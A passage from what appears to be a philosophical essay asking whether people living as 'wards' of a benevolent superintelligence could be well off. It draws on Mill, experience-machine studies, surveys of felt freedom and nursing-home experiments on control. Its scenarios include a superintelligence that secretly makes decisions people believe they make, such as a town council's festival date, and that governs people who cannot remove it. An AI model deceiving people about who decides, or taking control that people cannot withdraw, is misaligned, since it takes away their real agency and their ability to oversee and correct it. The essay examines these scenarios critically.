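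Dorsey (2018) argues in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* that if the usual examples are problematic, it cannot be because they are adaptive, though he takes no position on whether they are problematic. We can check this by varying the examples. The teenager who gave up composing has an adaptive preference, and there is nothing wrong with it. Suppose instead that a woman has plenty to eat and has always been free to eat it, but an eloquent guru persuades her that she deserves to starve. She has not adapted to a lack of food, yet her preference is at least as worrying as that of Enoch's malnourished woman. In these cases, we seem to be troubled by the harm or the false belief.

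In his earlier chapter *Adaptive preferences* (2012), Dorsey accepts that poor circumstances and a lack of opportunity can shape what people value, and that this poses some problem for a welfarist account of the minimum that everyone needs. In the later paper, he suggests that the word "adaptive" does not identify the problem. If he is right, critics of wardship should say what Ines has lost, which false beliefs she holds, or who has wronged her, instead of trying to show that she has adapted. For example, she falsely believes that the council chooses the festival date, and a critic can object to that without a theory of adaptive preference.

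### Whether people have adapted to independence

A defender of wardship can argue that the preference for independence may be adaptive too. Pettigrew defines a preference as adaptive if someone has it precisely because the option they favour is available and the alternative is not. Nobody has ever been able to choose a ruler who was reliably kind and much wiser than any government. People have had to run their own affairs or let other fallible people run them, so they may have come to prize independence because it was the best option they had.

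This charge has some historical support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the idea that individual autonomy is a basic moral and political value as very much a modern development in the Western tradition. Pettigrew also notes that even the most privileged people face limited options and often adapt to them. If adaptation alone made a choice less than autonomous, very few of anyone's choices would be safe from interference.

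A citizen who loves voting also does little better than Ines on several of the tests. She identifies wholeheartedly with her preference and does not resent the teachers who encouraged it. If they taught her about bad kings and never about good ones, they may have won her over unfairly. She does have power over her life, but the defender of wardship is questioning her love of that power.

However, some people have wanted independence when they could not get it. Douglass wanted his freedom more as he became more comfortable, although the law kept it out of his reach. The fox stopped wanting what it couldn't reach, so its way of adapting cannot explain his desire. But Elster also recognised counteradaptive preferences, in which people want something more because they can't have it, so in principle even Douglass's desire could be suspect. His example also doesn't show whether he would still have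 wanted freedom under a carer who, unlike his masters, took nothing from him.

If Dorsey is right that an adaptive preference can still be sound, defenders of wardship gain little by calling the love of independence adaptive. If he is wrong, the charge weakens both sides, because citizens and born wards have each learned to like the only arrangement open to them. The charge is much weaker against Marta, who could have had either arrangement when she voted for care.

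## Mill's pig, Socrates and the verdict of those who know both lives

Marta and Jonas lived as citizens for many years before they became wards, so they can compare the two lives from experience, unlike Ines and Theo. Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that only people who know both of two ways of living can competently judge which is better. If he was right, Ines and Theo's opinions on this question should be given no weight, however contented they are.

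### Happiness and content

Mill was answering critics who said utilitarianism was fit only for swine, because it makes pleasure the only thing worth having for its own sake. He replied that the critics were the ones insulting people, since they assumed people can enjoy only what a pig can. Earlier utilitarians had preferred mental pleasures to bodily ones mainly because they last longer, are safer and cost less. Mill agreed, but added that some kinds of pleasure are better in themselves, so quality matters as well as quantity.

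Mill also distinguished happiness from what he called content. A creature that can enjoy little is easy to satisfy. One with greater abilities needs more, can suffer more, and will always find its happiness imperfect, but it will not envy the simpler creature. "It is better to be a human being dissatisfied than a pig satisfied," he wrote, and better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a satisfied fool. If the pig or the fool disagrees, he argued, it is because they know only their own side of the question.

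Mill is objecting to the second premise of the contentment reply, that satisfaction constitutes welfare or reliably shows it. A ward might rate her life 9 because it contains much that is worth having, or because she has come to want very little. A harassed town councillor in a democracy might rate hers 6 and still be happier than the ward in Mill's sense. Mill can hold this and remain a welfarist, because he disagrees only about what welfare is.

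Ines has most of Mill's higher pleasures, which are those of the intellect, the feelings, the imagination and the moral sentiments, so she is not much like his pig. She plays and teaches music, and she cares about her friends. Mill says that when fairly fortunate people find life dull, the usual causes are selfishness and an uncultivated mind, and she has neither. He thinks anyone like her will live an enviable life if she escapes great misfortunes such as poverty and disease, and if bad laws or "subjection to the will of others" don't keep her from the sources of happiness within her reach. The superintelligence keeps her from one of these sources, a real share in correcting and improving her society. So for Mill, it matters how much that loss takes away from an otherwise excellent life.

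### Haydn and the oyster

Crisp (1997), in a guide to Mill's book, explains the idea of quality with a story. An angel offers a soul waiting in heaven a choice between two lives on earth. One is the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will write wonderful music, enjoy success and popularity, and die at seventy-seven. The other is the life of an oyster, which will feel only a mild pleasure, like floating very drunk in a warm bath. To get rid of the oyster life, the angel offers to make it as long as the soul likes.

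Jeremy Bentham, the utilitarian who most influenced Mill, measured a pleasure by its intensity and duration. Suppose each year of Haydn's life is worth 1,000 units of pleasure and each year of the oyster's is worth 1. Haydn's 77 years are then worth 77,000 units, and the oyster's life is worth more if it lasts more than 77,000 years. Many people would still choose Haydn's life, and Mill can agree with them, because he thinks no quantity of some pleasures can make up for the loss of others.

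Crisp points out a problem with this answer. If a series of pleasures starts with the oyster's and becomes slightly more like Haydn's at each step, then at some step a small change in the pleasure must make an infinitely large difference to its value, and it is hard to see why. Mill could say instead that Haydn's pleasures are only many thousands of times better, but then a long enough oyster life would be better than Haydn's.

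Mill's critics have usually presented him with a dilemma. If higher pleasures are better only because they are more pleasant, a large enough amount of a lower pleasure should outweigh them, and quality reduces to quantity. If they are better because they are nobler, then something besides pleasure is good, and Mill is no longer a hedonist. Crisp thinks Mill can reply that it is a basic fact that the nature of a pleasure affects how pleasant it is, just as Bentham has to treat it as a basic fact that longer pleasures are better. But Crisp also thinks Mill leaves it unclear why nobility, if it can make an enjoyable experience more valuable, should be worth nothing in an experience that nobody enjoys.

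A similar problem affects Mill's explanation of why no intelligent person would agree to become a fool. He considers pride, the love of independence and the love of power, but thinks the best name for the motive is "a sense of dignity", which everyone has to some degree. This sounds like a willingness to give up happiness for something else, but Mill denies it because he thinks dignity is an essential part of happiness for those who feel it strongly.

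That reply works better for some wards than for others. A first-generation ward who feels humiliated by having a ruler she cannot dismiss is less happy as a result, and Mill can count that as a loss. A ward born into the arrangement may have a strong sense of dignity about her music and none about politics. If she does not feel humiliated, Mill's explanation gives no reason to think she has lost anything. A critic who says she has lost something anyway values dignity apart from the happiness it brings, as Hill does, and has given up Mill's hedonism.

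Crisp's main complaint is that Mill's comparisons are too stark. Crisp would choose the pleasure of reading all of Jane Austen over any amount of mild massage, but he thinks it would be quite rational to give up one of her novels, *Northanger Abbey*, for a huge and varied amount of lower pleasure. Wardship is much more like giving up one novel than giving up literature. The wards lose one use of their higher faculties, governing themselves, but they keep the others and gain better health in which to enjoy them. So a person can prefer Socrates' life to the pig's and still choose to be a ward, unless losing self-government also damages the faculties the wards have kept.

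### A vote among the judges

Mill's test for comparing two ways of living can be set out as a procedure:

1. Find people who have experience of both and are equally capable of appreciating and enjoying both.
2. Ask which they prefer, apart from any feeling that they have a moral duty to prefer it.
3. If all or almost all of them prefer one, count it as the better.
4. If they would not give it up for any amount of the other, even though it brings more discontent, count it as better in kind.
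5. If they disagree, accept the view of the majority.

Mill thinks the verdict of people who know both lives is final, because there is no other way to settle which life is better. Even to learn which of two pains is worse, we have to ask people who have felt both. Crisp takes the verdict as evidence of which life is better, rather than as what makes it better. The judges prefer a life because it is better, so they can be wrong, though the majority is more likely to be right than the minority.

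The second step limits what the judges can tell us about wardship. A judge who thinks people have a duty to govern themselves must set that belief aside and say only which life is better to live. A verdict in favour of wardship would therefore not answer Sparrow, who objects to domination however pleasant it is.

In an invented example, a researcher asks 1,000 first-generation wards, some decades after the handover, whether they prefer wardship or self-government. Wardship gets 620 votes and self-government 380. But Mill would not count people who have lost the ability to appreciate one of the two lives, so the researcher also has the wards meet in small groups to agree on a budget for an imaginary town. Half of them can no longer follow the discussion or take any interest in it. Of these 500, 440 had preferred wardship and 60 self-government.

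To be fair, we should apply a similar check to the other side. The philosopher Alan Ryan, whom Crisp quotes, doubts that a philosopher who is "a half-hearted sensualist" can judge the attractions of debauchery. Likewise, a ward who has sulked for the decades since the handover is a poor judge of wardship. Suppose 150 of the remaining 500 have never let themselves enjoy wardship, and 140 of these prefer self-government.

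| Who counts as a judge | Prefer wardship | Prefer self-government | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 first-generation wards | 620 | 380 | Wardship, with 62% |
| The 500 who have kept the habit of self-rule | 180 | 320 | Self-government, with 64% |
| The 350 of these who have also enjoyed being wards | 170 | 180 | Self-government, with 51% |

The winner changes when the researcher removes the first group, and the lead nearly disappears when she removes the second. None of the results is close to "almost all", so Mill would have no grounds to call either life better in kind. If the verdict is only evidence, as Crisp thinks, a majority of ten among 350 people is very weak evidence.

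The researcher must also avoid deciding the result in advance. Mill doubts that anyone who remained equally capable of both kinds of pleasure ever "knowingly and calmly preferred the lower". If she treated a preference for wardship as a sign that someone had lost the capacity for self-rule, the result would always favour self-government. She should test people's capacities before she learns how they voted. Even then, some of the 500 may have let their interest in politics lapse because they knew it well and found it tedious. Mill believes that people lose their higher capacities before they settle for lower pleasures, but he offers no evidence that this is always the order.

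### Capacities that die without use

Mill calls the capacity for nobler feelings "a very tender plant" that hostile influences or simple neglect can kill. He thinks it soon dies in most young people if their work and company give them no chance to use it. They then become addicted to inferior pleasures because these are the only ones they can get or can still enjoy.

If the capacity for self-rule is like this, the ward society will run short of judges long before the first generation dies. Born wards cannot replace them, because they have known only one of the two lives. If the youngest first-generation ward had just begun to vote at eighteen and lives to 110, the last possible judge will die ninety-two years after the handover. Later generations will be able to read the old verdicts but not check them, because nobody will be left who can apply Mill's test. The superintelligence could prevent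 this by setting aside a self-governing island, as suggested earlier, since any born ward who spent several years there would become a judge.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has a more practical worry, which he calls human enfeeblement. According to Rousse's *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026), Russell fears that as AI systems take over people's work, people will gradually lose the knowledge and skill to maintain their own civilisation and become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". A welfarist should share this worry, because the passengers would be in great danger if the machines ever stopped. Russell's remedy is a culture that values autonomy, agency and ability.

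Rousse thinks people might lose something more important, the capacity to care. By caring he means being involved with people and projects in such a way that they matter, which is different from feeling affection. He divides it into four skills:

- Receptivity is the ability to be struck by something that deserves attention. People use it when they fall in love, and an app that offers a ready-made menu of partners leaves less room for it.
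- Articulation is turning a vague sense that something is wrong into words other people can act on. The phrase "sexual harassment" helped women organise against mistreatment they had found hard to name.
- Commitment under uncertainty is staking oneself on a project or a person without a guarantee.
- Coordination is making requests and promises, holding each other to them, and repairing the damage when they fail.

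Rousse argues that people must practise these skills to keep them. A system that settles every ambiguity and always picks the best option takes away the occasions for practice.

This would help explain how a society could become more contented as its members' lives got worse. People who care about fewer things have fewer disappointments, so enfeeblement might raise the wards' average above 9. A researcher could look for enfeeblement by asking people what has upset them lately. A ward who had stopped caring might have no answer, while Ines might mention a pupil who gave up the cello.

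Rousse's paper is conceptual and does not measure whether people who rely on AI come to care less. Wards who stop caring about politics might also still care about other things. Their friendships and tournaments exercise all four skills. A musician commits herself under uncertainty when she spends two years on a concerto she may never play well, and a sailing club depends on members who keep their promises.

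A wise carer could also guard against enfeeblement. Rousse draws on the psychologist Alison Gopnik, for whom a good caregiver supports the other person's growing autonomy and does not aim at a fixed outcome. A superintelligence that cared for people in this way would let Ines's council really choose the date of the festival, and let the town live with a bad choice. The townspeople would still be wards, but they could keep much of the habit of self-rule.

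### Whether any judge knows both lives

Socrates never lived as a pig, so we can fairly ask how he knows both sides of the question. Crisp admits that no judge can strictly have lived two whole lives. But he points out that people do most of the things pigs do, including eating, sleeping and playing, so we have a better idea of a pig's life than a pig has of ours.

First-generation wards are better placed than Socrates to compare the two lives, since they have lived both. But they were citizens when young and wards when older, so a man of eighty who says life was better under self-government may really miss being thirty. Sobel's point about memory also applies to them, since they know what it is like to become a ward but not what it is like to have always been one.

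The superintelligence might claim to know more lives than any person does. It could read every diary that citizens and wards had written, and predict how each person would feel under either arrangement. Compared with it, the wards and Socrates might all seem as limited as Mill's pig. If it judged that people are better off as wards, Mill's reasoning seems to imply that they should believe it.

However, Mill's judges must be able to enjoy both lives, which takes more than information about them. Crisp says that someone who reads Hegel without understanding a word, and likes it only because it reminds him of a beautiful lecturer, is no judge of the pleasures of philosophy. The superintelligence has never lost an election or depended on a carer it could not dismiss. People share hunger and sleep with pigs, but a machine may share very little with people. If the superintelligence could have human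 experiences, this reply would fail, and its opinion about which life is better would deserve great weight.

Its opinion about who should rule would be a separate matter. Socrates may live better than the fool, but this gives him no right to govern the fool. Crisp notes that people can accept Mill's ranking of pleasures without letting it determine public policy. Mill remained a democrat because he thought democracy offered the best chance, over time, of giving many people lives rich in higher pleasures. He might have accepted a ruler that could reliably do better, but he would have needed an argument about what such rule does to people, because the superiority of the ruler's own life would not be enough.

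### Attachment to the life one already has

A judge who knows both lives may still favour the one she is living now. The best evidence comes from experiments on Nozick's experience machine. Several studies have found that most people would refuse to plug in, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers 2013), 66 of 79 first-year university students (84%) chose reality when given Nozick's original scenario. Many philosophers have concluded that people value contact with reality as well as pleasure.

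De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tested another explanation by turning the choice around. He asked American undergraduates to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all their lives because of a mistake, and that they could now leave. There were three groups of 24 students, and he told each group something different about the real lives they would return to. The Chronicle of Higher Education gives the results:

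| What the students learned about their real lives | Chose to leave the machine |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| They were prisoners in a maximum security prison | 13% |
| They were multimillionaire artists in Monaco | 50% |

If people cared mainly about reality, most of the students should have wanted to leave, at least for Monaco. De Brigard concludes that people are reluctant to abandon the life they have had so far, whether or not it is real. Psychologists use the term "status quo bias" for an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard 2025), he writes that people may also refuse the machine because they dislike risk.

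Weijers, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (2013), describes the same bias in everyday choices. When experimenters gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar and then let them swap, only about 10% did. Another study compared electricity customers who had a reliable but expensive supply with customers who had a cheaper one that failed more often. When offered six combinations of price and reliability, 60% of one group and 58% of the other chose the combination they already had, and only 6% of each group chose the other group's.

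De Brigard's groups were small, and the 13% who chose to leave for prison were three students. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objects that De Brigard's scenarios make the machine the familiar option, so they may be biased in its favour. To reduce bias in both directions, Weijers described a stranger called Boris, who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality and had enjoyed the machine much more. About 55% of the students said that Boris should choose the machine. Rowland then changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of 81 people chose reality for him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticises Rowland for not letting people answer that the two lives were equally good, but when the 73 explained their choice, only one said that it made no difference. Most people therefore seem to put some value on reality,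 though many will give it up for enough pleasure.

Some attachment to a familiar life is also reasonable, because leaving the machine would mean losing everyone one knows. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, found that 42% of 140 people thought it best for themselves to enter a machine. The share rose to 68% among another 101 people, who were told that their families and friends had already entered machines of their own.

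After decades under the superintelligence, people are used to being wards, so status quo bias may explain some of the 620 votes for wardship. At the handover, the bias would have favoured life without a guardian, and Marta voted for care despite it. Her vote would be excellent evidence if she had known what she was choosing, but nobody had yet been a ward, so none of the voters was a competent judge by Mill's standard.

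The researcher could borrow from Weijers and ask first-generation wards to advise a stranger who has spent thirty years under each arrangement and whose friends will stay with her whatever she chooses. Their answers might well differ from those they gave about themselves. According to *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (2019), some people who refuse the machine for themselves would advise a stranger to enter it permanently. The adviser has nothing to lose, which may make the advice less biased or less careful.

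## Whether people need control over their lives to be satisfied

No real person has exchanged self-government for the care of a superintelligence, so nobody can ask first-generation wards how satisfied they are. People who make the contentment reply assume that these wards would be satisfied. Critics disagree, saying that people need control over their lives. Because this is a claim about human beings as they are now, researchers have been able to test it. They have asked very large numbers of people how free they feel, and in a few small experiments they have given people more control and recorded what happened.

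### Felt freedom in the surveys

The World Values Survey asks people in many countries to rate, from 1 to 10, how much freedom of choice and control they feel they have over the way their lives turn out. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart and three colleagues used this question in *Development, Freedom, and Rising Happiness* (2008), which covers national surveys from 1981 to 2007. Happiness rose in 45 of the 52 countries with enough data to show a trend. They argue that economic growth, democracy and tolerance of minorities gave people more choice, which made them feel freer and therefore happier.

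The trend is good evidence that a whole country can become happier, which many psychologists had doubted. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because many of these countries grew richer and freer in the same years. Happiness may also help keep a democracy stable, in which case happy countries would tend to be democratic even if voting made no one happier.

Verme (2009) used the same question in *Happiness, freedom and control* and found that people's answers predicted their life satisfaction better than their health, income, job, marriage or religion did. Verme hypothesizes that people value freedom of choice more if they think results depend on their own effort and skill rather than on fate. A student who thinks a coin toss decides her grades, for example, has little reason to care which course she takes. Born wards might reasonably think that the superintelligence decides most of what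 happens to them, and if Verme is right, they would miss having a choice less than Marta would.

In this kind of survey, however, the same person answers both questions at the same time. Cheerful people may report both more control and more satisfaction than gloomy people, even if control has no effect on satisfaction. The question about control also combines it with choice, so someone with fifty careers to choose from but no influence over whether she succeeds in any of them would not know how to answer.

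*International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of the latest *World Happiness Report*, compares national averages instead of individuals. It uses Gallup's surveys of 155 countries between 2005 and 2025. It measures freedom by the share of people who say they are satisfied with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives. The outcome is each country's average place on the 0-to-10 ladder also used for the happiness rankings.

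For two countries alike in income, health, social support, generosity and perceived corruption, the model predicts a score about 0.15 points higher on the ladder (range 0.10 to 0.21) where the share of people satisfied with their freedom is ten percentage points higher. The same difference in the share of people with a friend or relative to count on is associated with a larger gap, about 0.28 points.

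Cheerful people may rate both their freedom and their lives highly, which could create an association between the two. To test this, Helliwell and colleagues randomly split each country's respondents into two halves and used one half's answers about freedom to predict the other half's place on the ladder. The association weakened by less than 6%, so individual moods cannot explain much of it. National habits in answering surveys could still explain it, since both halves share them.

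When they also added to the model how often people had laughed, enjoyed themselves or done something interesting the day before, the estimate for freedom fell by about half. They infer that freedom improves people's view of their lives largely through such feelings. That helps the defender of wardship somewhat, because sailing races and music also make people laugh and enjoy themselves. A carer might be able to replace part of what freedom does for satisfaction, though on these figures about half could not be replaced this way.

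### Autonomy against money

People in rich countries tend to feel freer, which raises the question of whether money or freedom does more for them. Fischer and Boer (2011), in *What Is More Important for National Well-Being*, pooled published studies of 420,599 people in 63 societies. The studies measured distress rather than satisfaction, using questionnaires on general mental health, anxiety and exhaustion at work. Fischer and Boer compared each country's average distress with its wealth and its individualism, an index of how far its culture encourages people to choose their own course in life.

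Anxiety and exhaustion were lower in wealthier countries and in more individualistic ones. When Fischer and Boer put both factors into the same model, individualism still predicted less distress, on all their measures, and wealth did not. Among equally wealthy countries, exhaustion averaged about 4 points lower on a scale of 0 to 100 for each increase of roughly one standard deviation in individualism. Fischer and Boer conclude that money helps people mainly by giving them autonomy.

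If that is right, giving people the wards' wealth without autonomy would do little for them. But an individualist culture differs from control over one's life, since people can admire independence and have very little of it. One of the scales in the index, Inglehart's, is also based partly on how happy people say they are, so some of the link may come from how the index is constructed.

The relationship between individualism and distress was also nonlinear. On the general questionnaire, more individualism went with more distress among the most traditional societies and with less distress among European ones, though the improvement levelled off at the highest levels of individualism. For general distress and exhaustion, the link also looked weaker in rich countries, and the ward society is very rich. Low distress is also a rough guide to life satisfaction, which the wards rate at 9. Across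 the 30 countries with data on both, the correlation between the combined distress measure and life satisfaction was −0.35.

### Feeling free without being free

Felt control is how much control a person believes she has, while real control is how much her choices determine what happens. Ines has more felt control than real control over the date of the harvest festival. If a surveyor asked whether she was satisfied with her freedom, she would sincerely say yes.

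Whole countries can be in a similar position. Gallup's *People Worldwide More Satisfied With Their Freedom in Life* (2026) covers 138 countries in 2025. In the median country, 82% of adults were satisfied with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives, up from 71% in 2006. Over the same two decades, Freedom House, which rates countries on political rights and civil liberties, recorded a steady decline in these freedoms. The table shows some of Gallup's results alongside the places on the ladder that Helliwell and colleagues report for 2023 to 2025.

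| Country | Satisfied with their freedom | Freedom House's rating | Average place on the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Over 90% | Very low | 6.82 |
| Vietnam | Over 90% | Very low | 6.43 |
| Bahrain | Over 90% | Very low | 6.25 |
| Cambodia | Over 90% | Very low | 4.46 |
| Greece | 48% | High | 5.70 |

The United States also averages 6.82, so residents of the Emirates, who cannot vote their rulers out, rate their lives as highly as Americans do. A defender of wardship can fairly say that people do not seem to need political control to be satisfied. But most residents of the Emirates are foreigners who chose to move there and can go home, which no ward can do. Gallup also warns that people in highly restricted countries may feel pressure to say that they are satisfied, as Douglass reported that slaves did. Cambodia's low place on the ladder suggests that feeling free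 does not make up for being poor.

The wording also matters, because the question is whether people are satisfied with their freedom, and someone who wants very little freedom is easily satisfied. Berlin's prisoner, who no longer wants to leave his cell, could truthfully answer yes.

Money seems to affect the answers as well. In countries where few people struggle to live on their incomes, more people are satisfied with their freedom. This makes sense, since a woman who cannot afford to leave her job has fewer choices than the law allows her. A superintelligence could therefore probably raise the wards' satisfaction with their freedom by making them richer.

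The newer figures support part of Inglehart's explanation and weaken another part. Across 29 countries in the Balkans, the Caucasus, and Eastern and Central Europe, the median share of people satisfied with their freedom rose from 49% in 2009 to 82% in 2025. Most of the countries that have climbed a full point or more on the ladder since 2006–2010 are in Central and Eastern Europe. By the estimate above, a rise of 33 percentage points in felt freedom would go with about half a point on the ladder, so it could explain a good part of the improvement but not all of it. But felt freedom rose around the world while political freedom declined, so democracy can't be the main reason people have come to feel freer lately.

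Real opportunities still make some difference to how people feel. *Economic Freedom, Individual Perceptions of Life Control, and Life Satisfaction*, which uses the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, links a country's economic freedom to both felt control and life satisfaction. Economic freedom here includes secure property and the right to trade, which researchers can judge without asking people how free they feel. The wards may have a great deal of this freedom, but only as long as the superintelligence allows it. A survey would not detect this dependence unless the wards worried about it.

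### Experiments in nursing homes

To find out whether control makes people happier, researchers have to change how much control people have. The psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin did this in a Connecticut nursing home and published the results in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976). They suspected that the poor condition of many residents was partly due to the residents having almost no decisions to make.

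The home's administrator called a meeting on each of two floors. On one, she told residents that they were responsible for themselves and should decide how to arrange their rooms and spend their time. They could choose a plant to look after and pick which night to see a film. On the other floor, she stressed that the staff were responsible for the residents. These residents got plants too, but the nurses watered them, and the staff chose which night each resident would see the film.

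*Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, in the World Database of Happiness, gives the happiness scores, converted to a scale from 0 to 10. In the month between the two measurements, the average rose from 6.31 to 6.65 on the first floor and fell from 5.99 to 5.84 on the second. The changes differ by about half a point, which is large for an intervention as small as a meeting, a plant and a choice of film night. The nurses also judged that most residents on the first floor had improved and most on the second had got worse.

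The experiment is much weaker than its fame suggests. Langer and Rodin assigned whole floors to the two treatments, so a popular nurse or a bad cold on one floor could have produced the difference. Only 45 residents provided happiness scores, about half of those the researchers approached. Eighteen months later, the first group still seemed to be doing better, and 7 of its 47 members had died, compared with 13 of 44 in the other group. With so few people, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eleven.

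Another 1976 experiment, by the psychologist Richard Schulz, separated control from predictability. Schulz divided about forty residents of a retirement home into four groups for two months. One group decided when students would visit and for how long. A second had no say but knew in advance when the student would come. A third got visits at random times, and a fourth got none. Residents who controlled the visits did better than those who got random visits or none, but no better than those who only knew when to expect them.

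Schulz did not find an advantage of control over predictability, which is a difficulty for the view that people need control itself. A resident may like deciding when her visitor comes mainly because she can then look forward to the visit, and a reliable carer can give her that without letting her decide. The superintelligence could make its rules perfectly predictable. But Schulz had only about ten people in each group, so he could easily have missed a real advantage of control.

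Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed up two to three and a half years after the visits ended. They found that the residents who had benefited had declined sharply, while those who had received random visits or none had stayed about the same. Losing the students' company cannot fully explain the decline, because the residents visited at random had lost it too. Schulz and Hanusa suggested that the residents who declined had come to rely on a benefit that ended when the students left. But Langer and Rodin's residents had learned to think of themselves as responsible, and could continue to do so after the researchers left.

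If a few months of predictable visits can leave people worse off when they stop, first-generation wards might also be worse off after losing self-government they had for decades. Wards born into the arrangement would have no self-government to lose. But the greater danger may be that the superintelligence withdraws its care, which would leave Russell's cruise passengers in the position of Schulz's residents when the visits stopped.

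In Langer and Rodin's experiment, residents on both floors depended on the same administrator, who kept full authority, and none of them could vote on who ran the home. The experiment therefore compared two ways of looking after dependent people, and the residents did better when they were left some decisions. The ward society already does this on a much larger scale, since the wards choose their friends, partners and pastimes. Its defenders can claim the experiment as support for this kind of wardship.

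A later test in Ohio came closer to the kind of care that critics fear. World Database of Happiness' *Study Banziger & Roush (1983)* describes three groups among 40 nursing-home residents. The administrator told one group to make their own decisions, and put them in charge of filling a bird feeder at their window. She told another group, "your happiness is our responsibility", which a benevolent superintelligence might also say sincerely. The third group served as a control. Because the first group had birds to watch as well as more responsibility, any advantage it showed might have come from the birds.

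### Voting in Switzerland

None of these residents shared in making laws. The best-known evidence on whether sharing in lawmaking makes people more satisfied comes from Switzerland, where cantons differ in how easily citizens can force a vote on laws and public spending. In *Happiness, Economy and Institutions* (2000), the economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer used a survey of more than 6,000 residents from the early 1990s and scored each canton's direct democracy from 1 to 6. One extra point was associated with an increase of about 2.8 percentage points in the share of people who called themselves completely satisfied. The gap between Geneva, which scored lowest, and Basel-Landschaft, which scored near the top, was about 11 percentage points.

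Frey and Stutzer concluded that people gain something from having a say in their laws, whatever the result, and they call this procedural utility. They compared citizens with resident foreigners, who live under the same cantonal laws but cannot vote on them, and found that the link between direct democracy and satisfaction was weaker among the foreigners. If direct democracy helped people only by producing better laws, which the wards could get from the superintelligence, foreigners should benefit as much as citizens.

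The comparison is a clever one for this debate because the foreigners are in some ways like wards, living under good laws that they have no power to change. But citizens may vote for laws that suit citizens, in which case foreigners would gain less from direct democracy even if nobody enjoyed voting. Foreigners also differ from the Swiss in income, language and what they compare their lives with.

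David Dorn and colleagues cast doubt on the basic finding in *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited* (2008). Using newer data from the Swiss Household Panel, they found no robust link between direct democracy and satisfaction after accounting for language. French- and Italian-speaking cantons tend to have less direct democracy, and people who speak different languages may also differ in how they live or how they answer surveys. If so, Frey and Stutzer may have attributed to referendums a difference between Geneva and Basel-Landschaft that was due to culture.

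A year earlier, Dorn and colleagues had compared 28 countries and found a result more favourable to democracy. People were happier in more democratic countries, especially where democracy was long established, even after controlling for income, language and religion. The comparison is limited because democracies differ from other countries in many ways besides who makes the laws.

Even if the Swiss result were solid, we could learn little about wardship from it. Frey and Stutzer were comparing people who vote often with people who vote more often. Every canton has elections, so a citizen of Geneva could still help remove her government without referendums.

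### How satisfied the wards would be

A rough calculation shows how much the wards' life satisfaction might fall if they felt less free. Suppose 95% of them are satisfied with their freedom until someone reveals that the superintelligence has been choosing the festival dates, along with much else that people thought they had decided. The share satisfied with their freedom then falls to 48%, the level in Greece. Helliwell and colleagues' estimate implies that average life satisfaction would fall by about 0.7, from 9 to 8.3. That is still higher than Finland's average, although the two surveys ask different questions.

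The calculation treats a difference between countries as if it were the effect of a change within one, and it applies the estimate far outside the conditions it came from. All of those countries have human governments, and even autocrats sometimes lose power. Nobody knows how people would feel if they could never remove their ruler, and the loss might be far worse than the model suggests. But the critics' case against premise 1 depends on the loss being far worse, and so far they have no evidence that it would be.

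Born wards are harder to predict. Fischer and Boer discuss self-determination theory, which holds that everyone needs autonomy, competence and close relationships to be happy. If this is true, people who grew up under the superintelligence would still need autonomy. However, autonomy in this theory means acting by one's own choice, and Ines does that whenever she plays the cello. The theory gives no special importance to making laws. Verme's hypothesis also suggests that people who see less connection between their efforts and what happens to them want less choice. All the people in these studies grew up outside wardship, so we cannot tell from them which of these would matter more for Ines.

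The defender of wardship can therefore draw a plausible version of premise 1 from this evidence. People who choose how to spend their days, know what to expect and have friends to count on would probably be satisfied, though it is much less certain whether they also need a vote. She has to give up the idea of a carer who does everything for people, because even a little responsibility may have been good for the residents in Connecticut.

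The critic can use that concession. If people do better when they make their own decisions, a benevolent superintelligence has a reason to hand back as many as it safely can, perhaps including much of the law. But it could more easily let people think they are deciding. Ines's council may satisfy her as much as a real one would, at least until she finds out, and the two councils would score equally well on every survey described here. So the critic's position is weaker on premise 1 but somewhat stronger on premise 2, because a high score for felt freedom is poor evidence that people have the freedom they value.

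The data don't show whether control matters apart from satisfaction, because the researchers measured the value of control by its effect on satisfaction, distress or health. Frey and Stutzer come closest to separating the two, but their procedural utility is still a kind of satisfaction. A Swiss voter who read Dorn's reanalysis and accepted that referendums had never made her happier could still object to losing her vote.

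## Whether well-kept pets and farm animals are wronged

The studies of control and satisfaction concern people, none of whom has been a ward. Pets resemble wards in that they cannot dismiss their carers. Healey and Pepper (2025) report in *Pets, Power and Legitimacy* that more than half of the world's people live with a pet, and that Britain has 10.6 million dogs and 10.8 million cats, compared with 14.4 million children. Wozniak welcomed life as a pet and Sparrow warned against it, but philosophers who write about animals disagree about whether keeping a pet wrongs it even when it is well cared for.

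### Dependence that never ends

Gary Francione, a law professor at Rutgers University, thinks people should stop breeding pets, partly because the law treats them as property and so lets owners decide how much the animals' interests are worth. *Pets and Slavery* (2016) replies that hardly anyone thinks of a pet as property. A man may carve up his own table for fun, but most people would want him imprisoned for doing the same to his dog.

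In his 2012 essay *Pets*, published by Abolitionist Approach, Francione objects to keeping dogs as pets even if their legal status were closer to that of children. Dogs depend on their owners for food, exercise, affection and permission to go outside. Children depend on adults in the same way, but most of them grow up, while dogs stay in what he calls a "netherworld of vulnerability". He also says breeders have made dogs "compliant and servile". Francione lives with five rescued dogs and encourages other people to adopt, but he would not let dogs breed even if only two were left in the world and every puppy would have a home as loving as his.

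It is hard to see whom ending dog breeding would help. The puppies would have had good lives, and they gain nothing by not being born. But Francione objects to bringing creatures into permanent dependence, whether or not they enjoy it.

His argument applies to the ward society with one important difference. Most dogs could not manage without people, so ending their dependence would mean ending dogs. Human children can grow up to govern themselves, so people could end wardship and go on having children.

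### Power over pets

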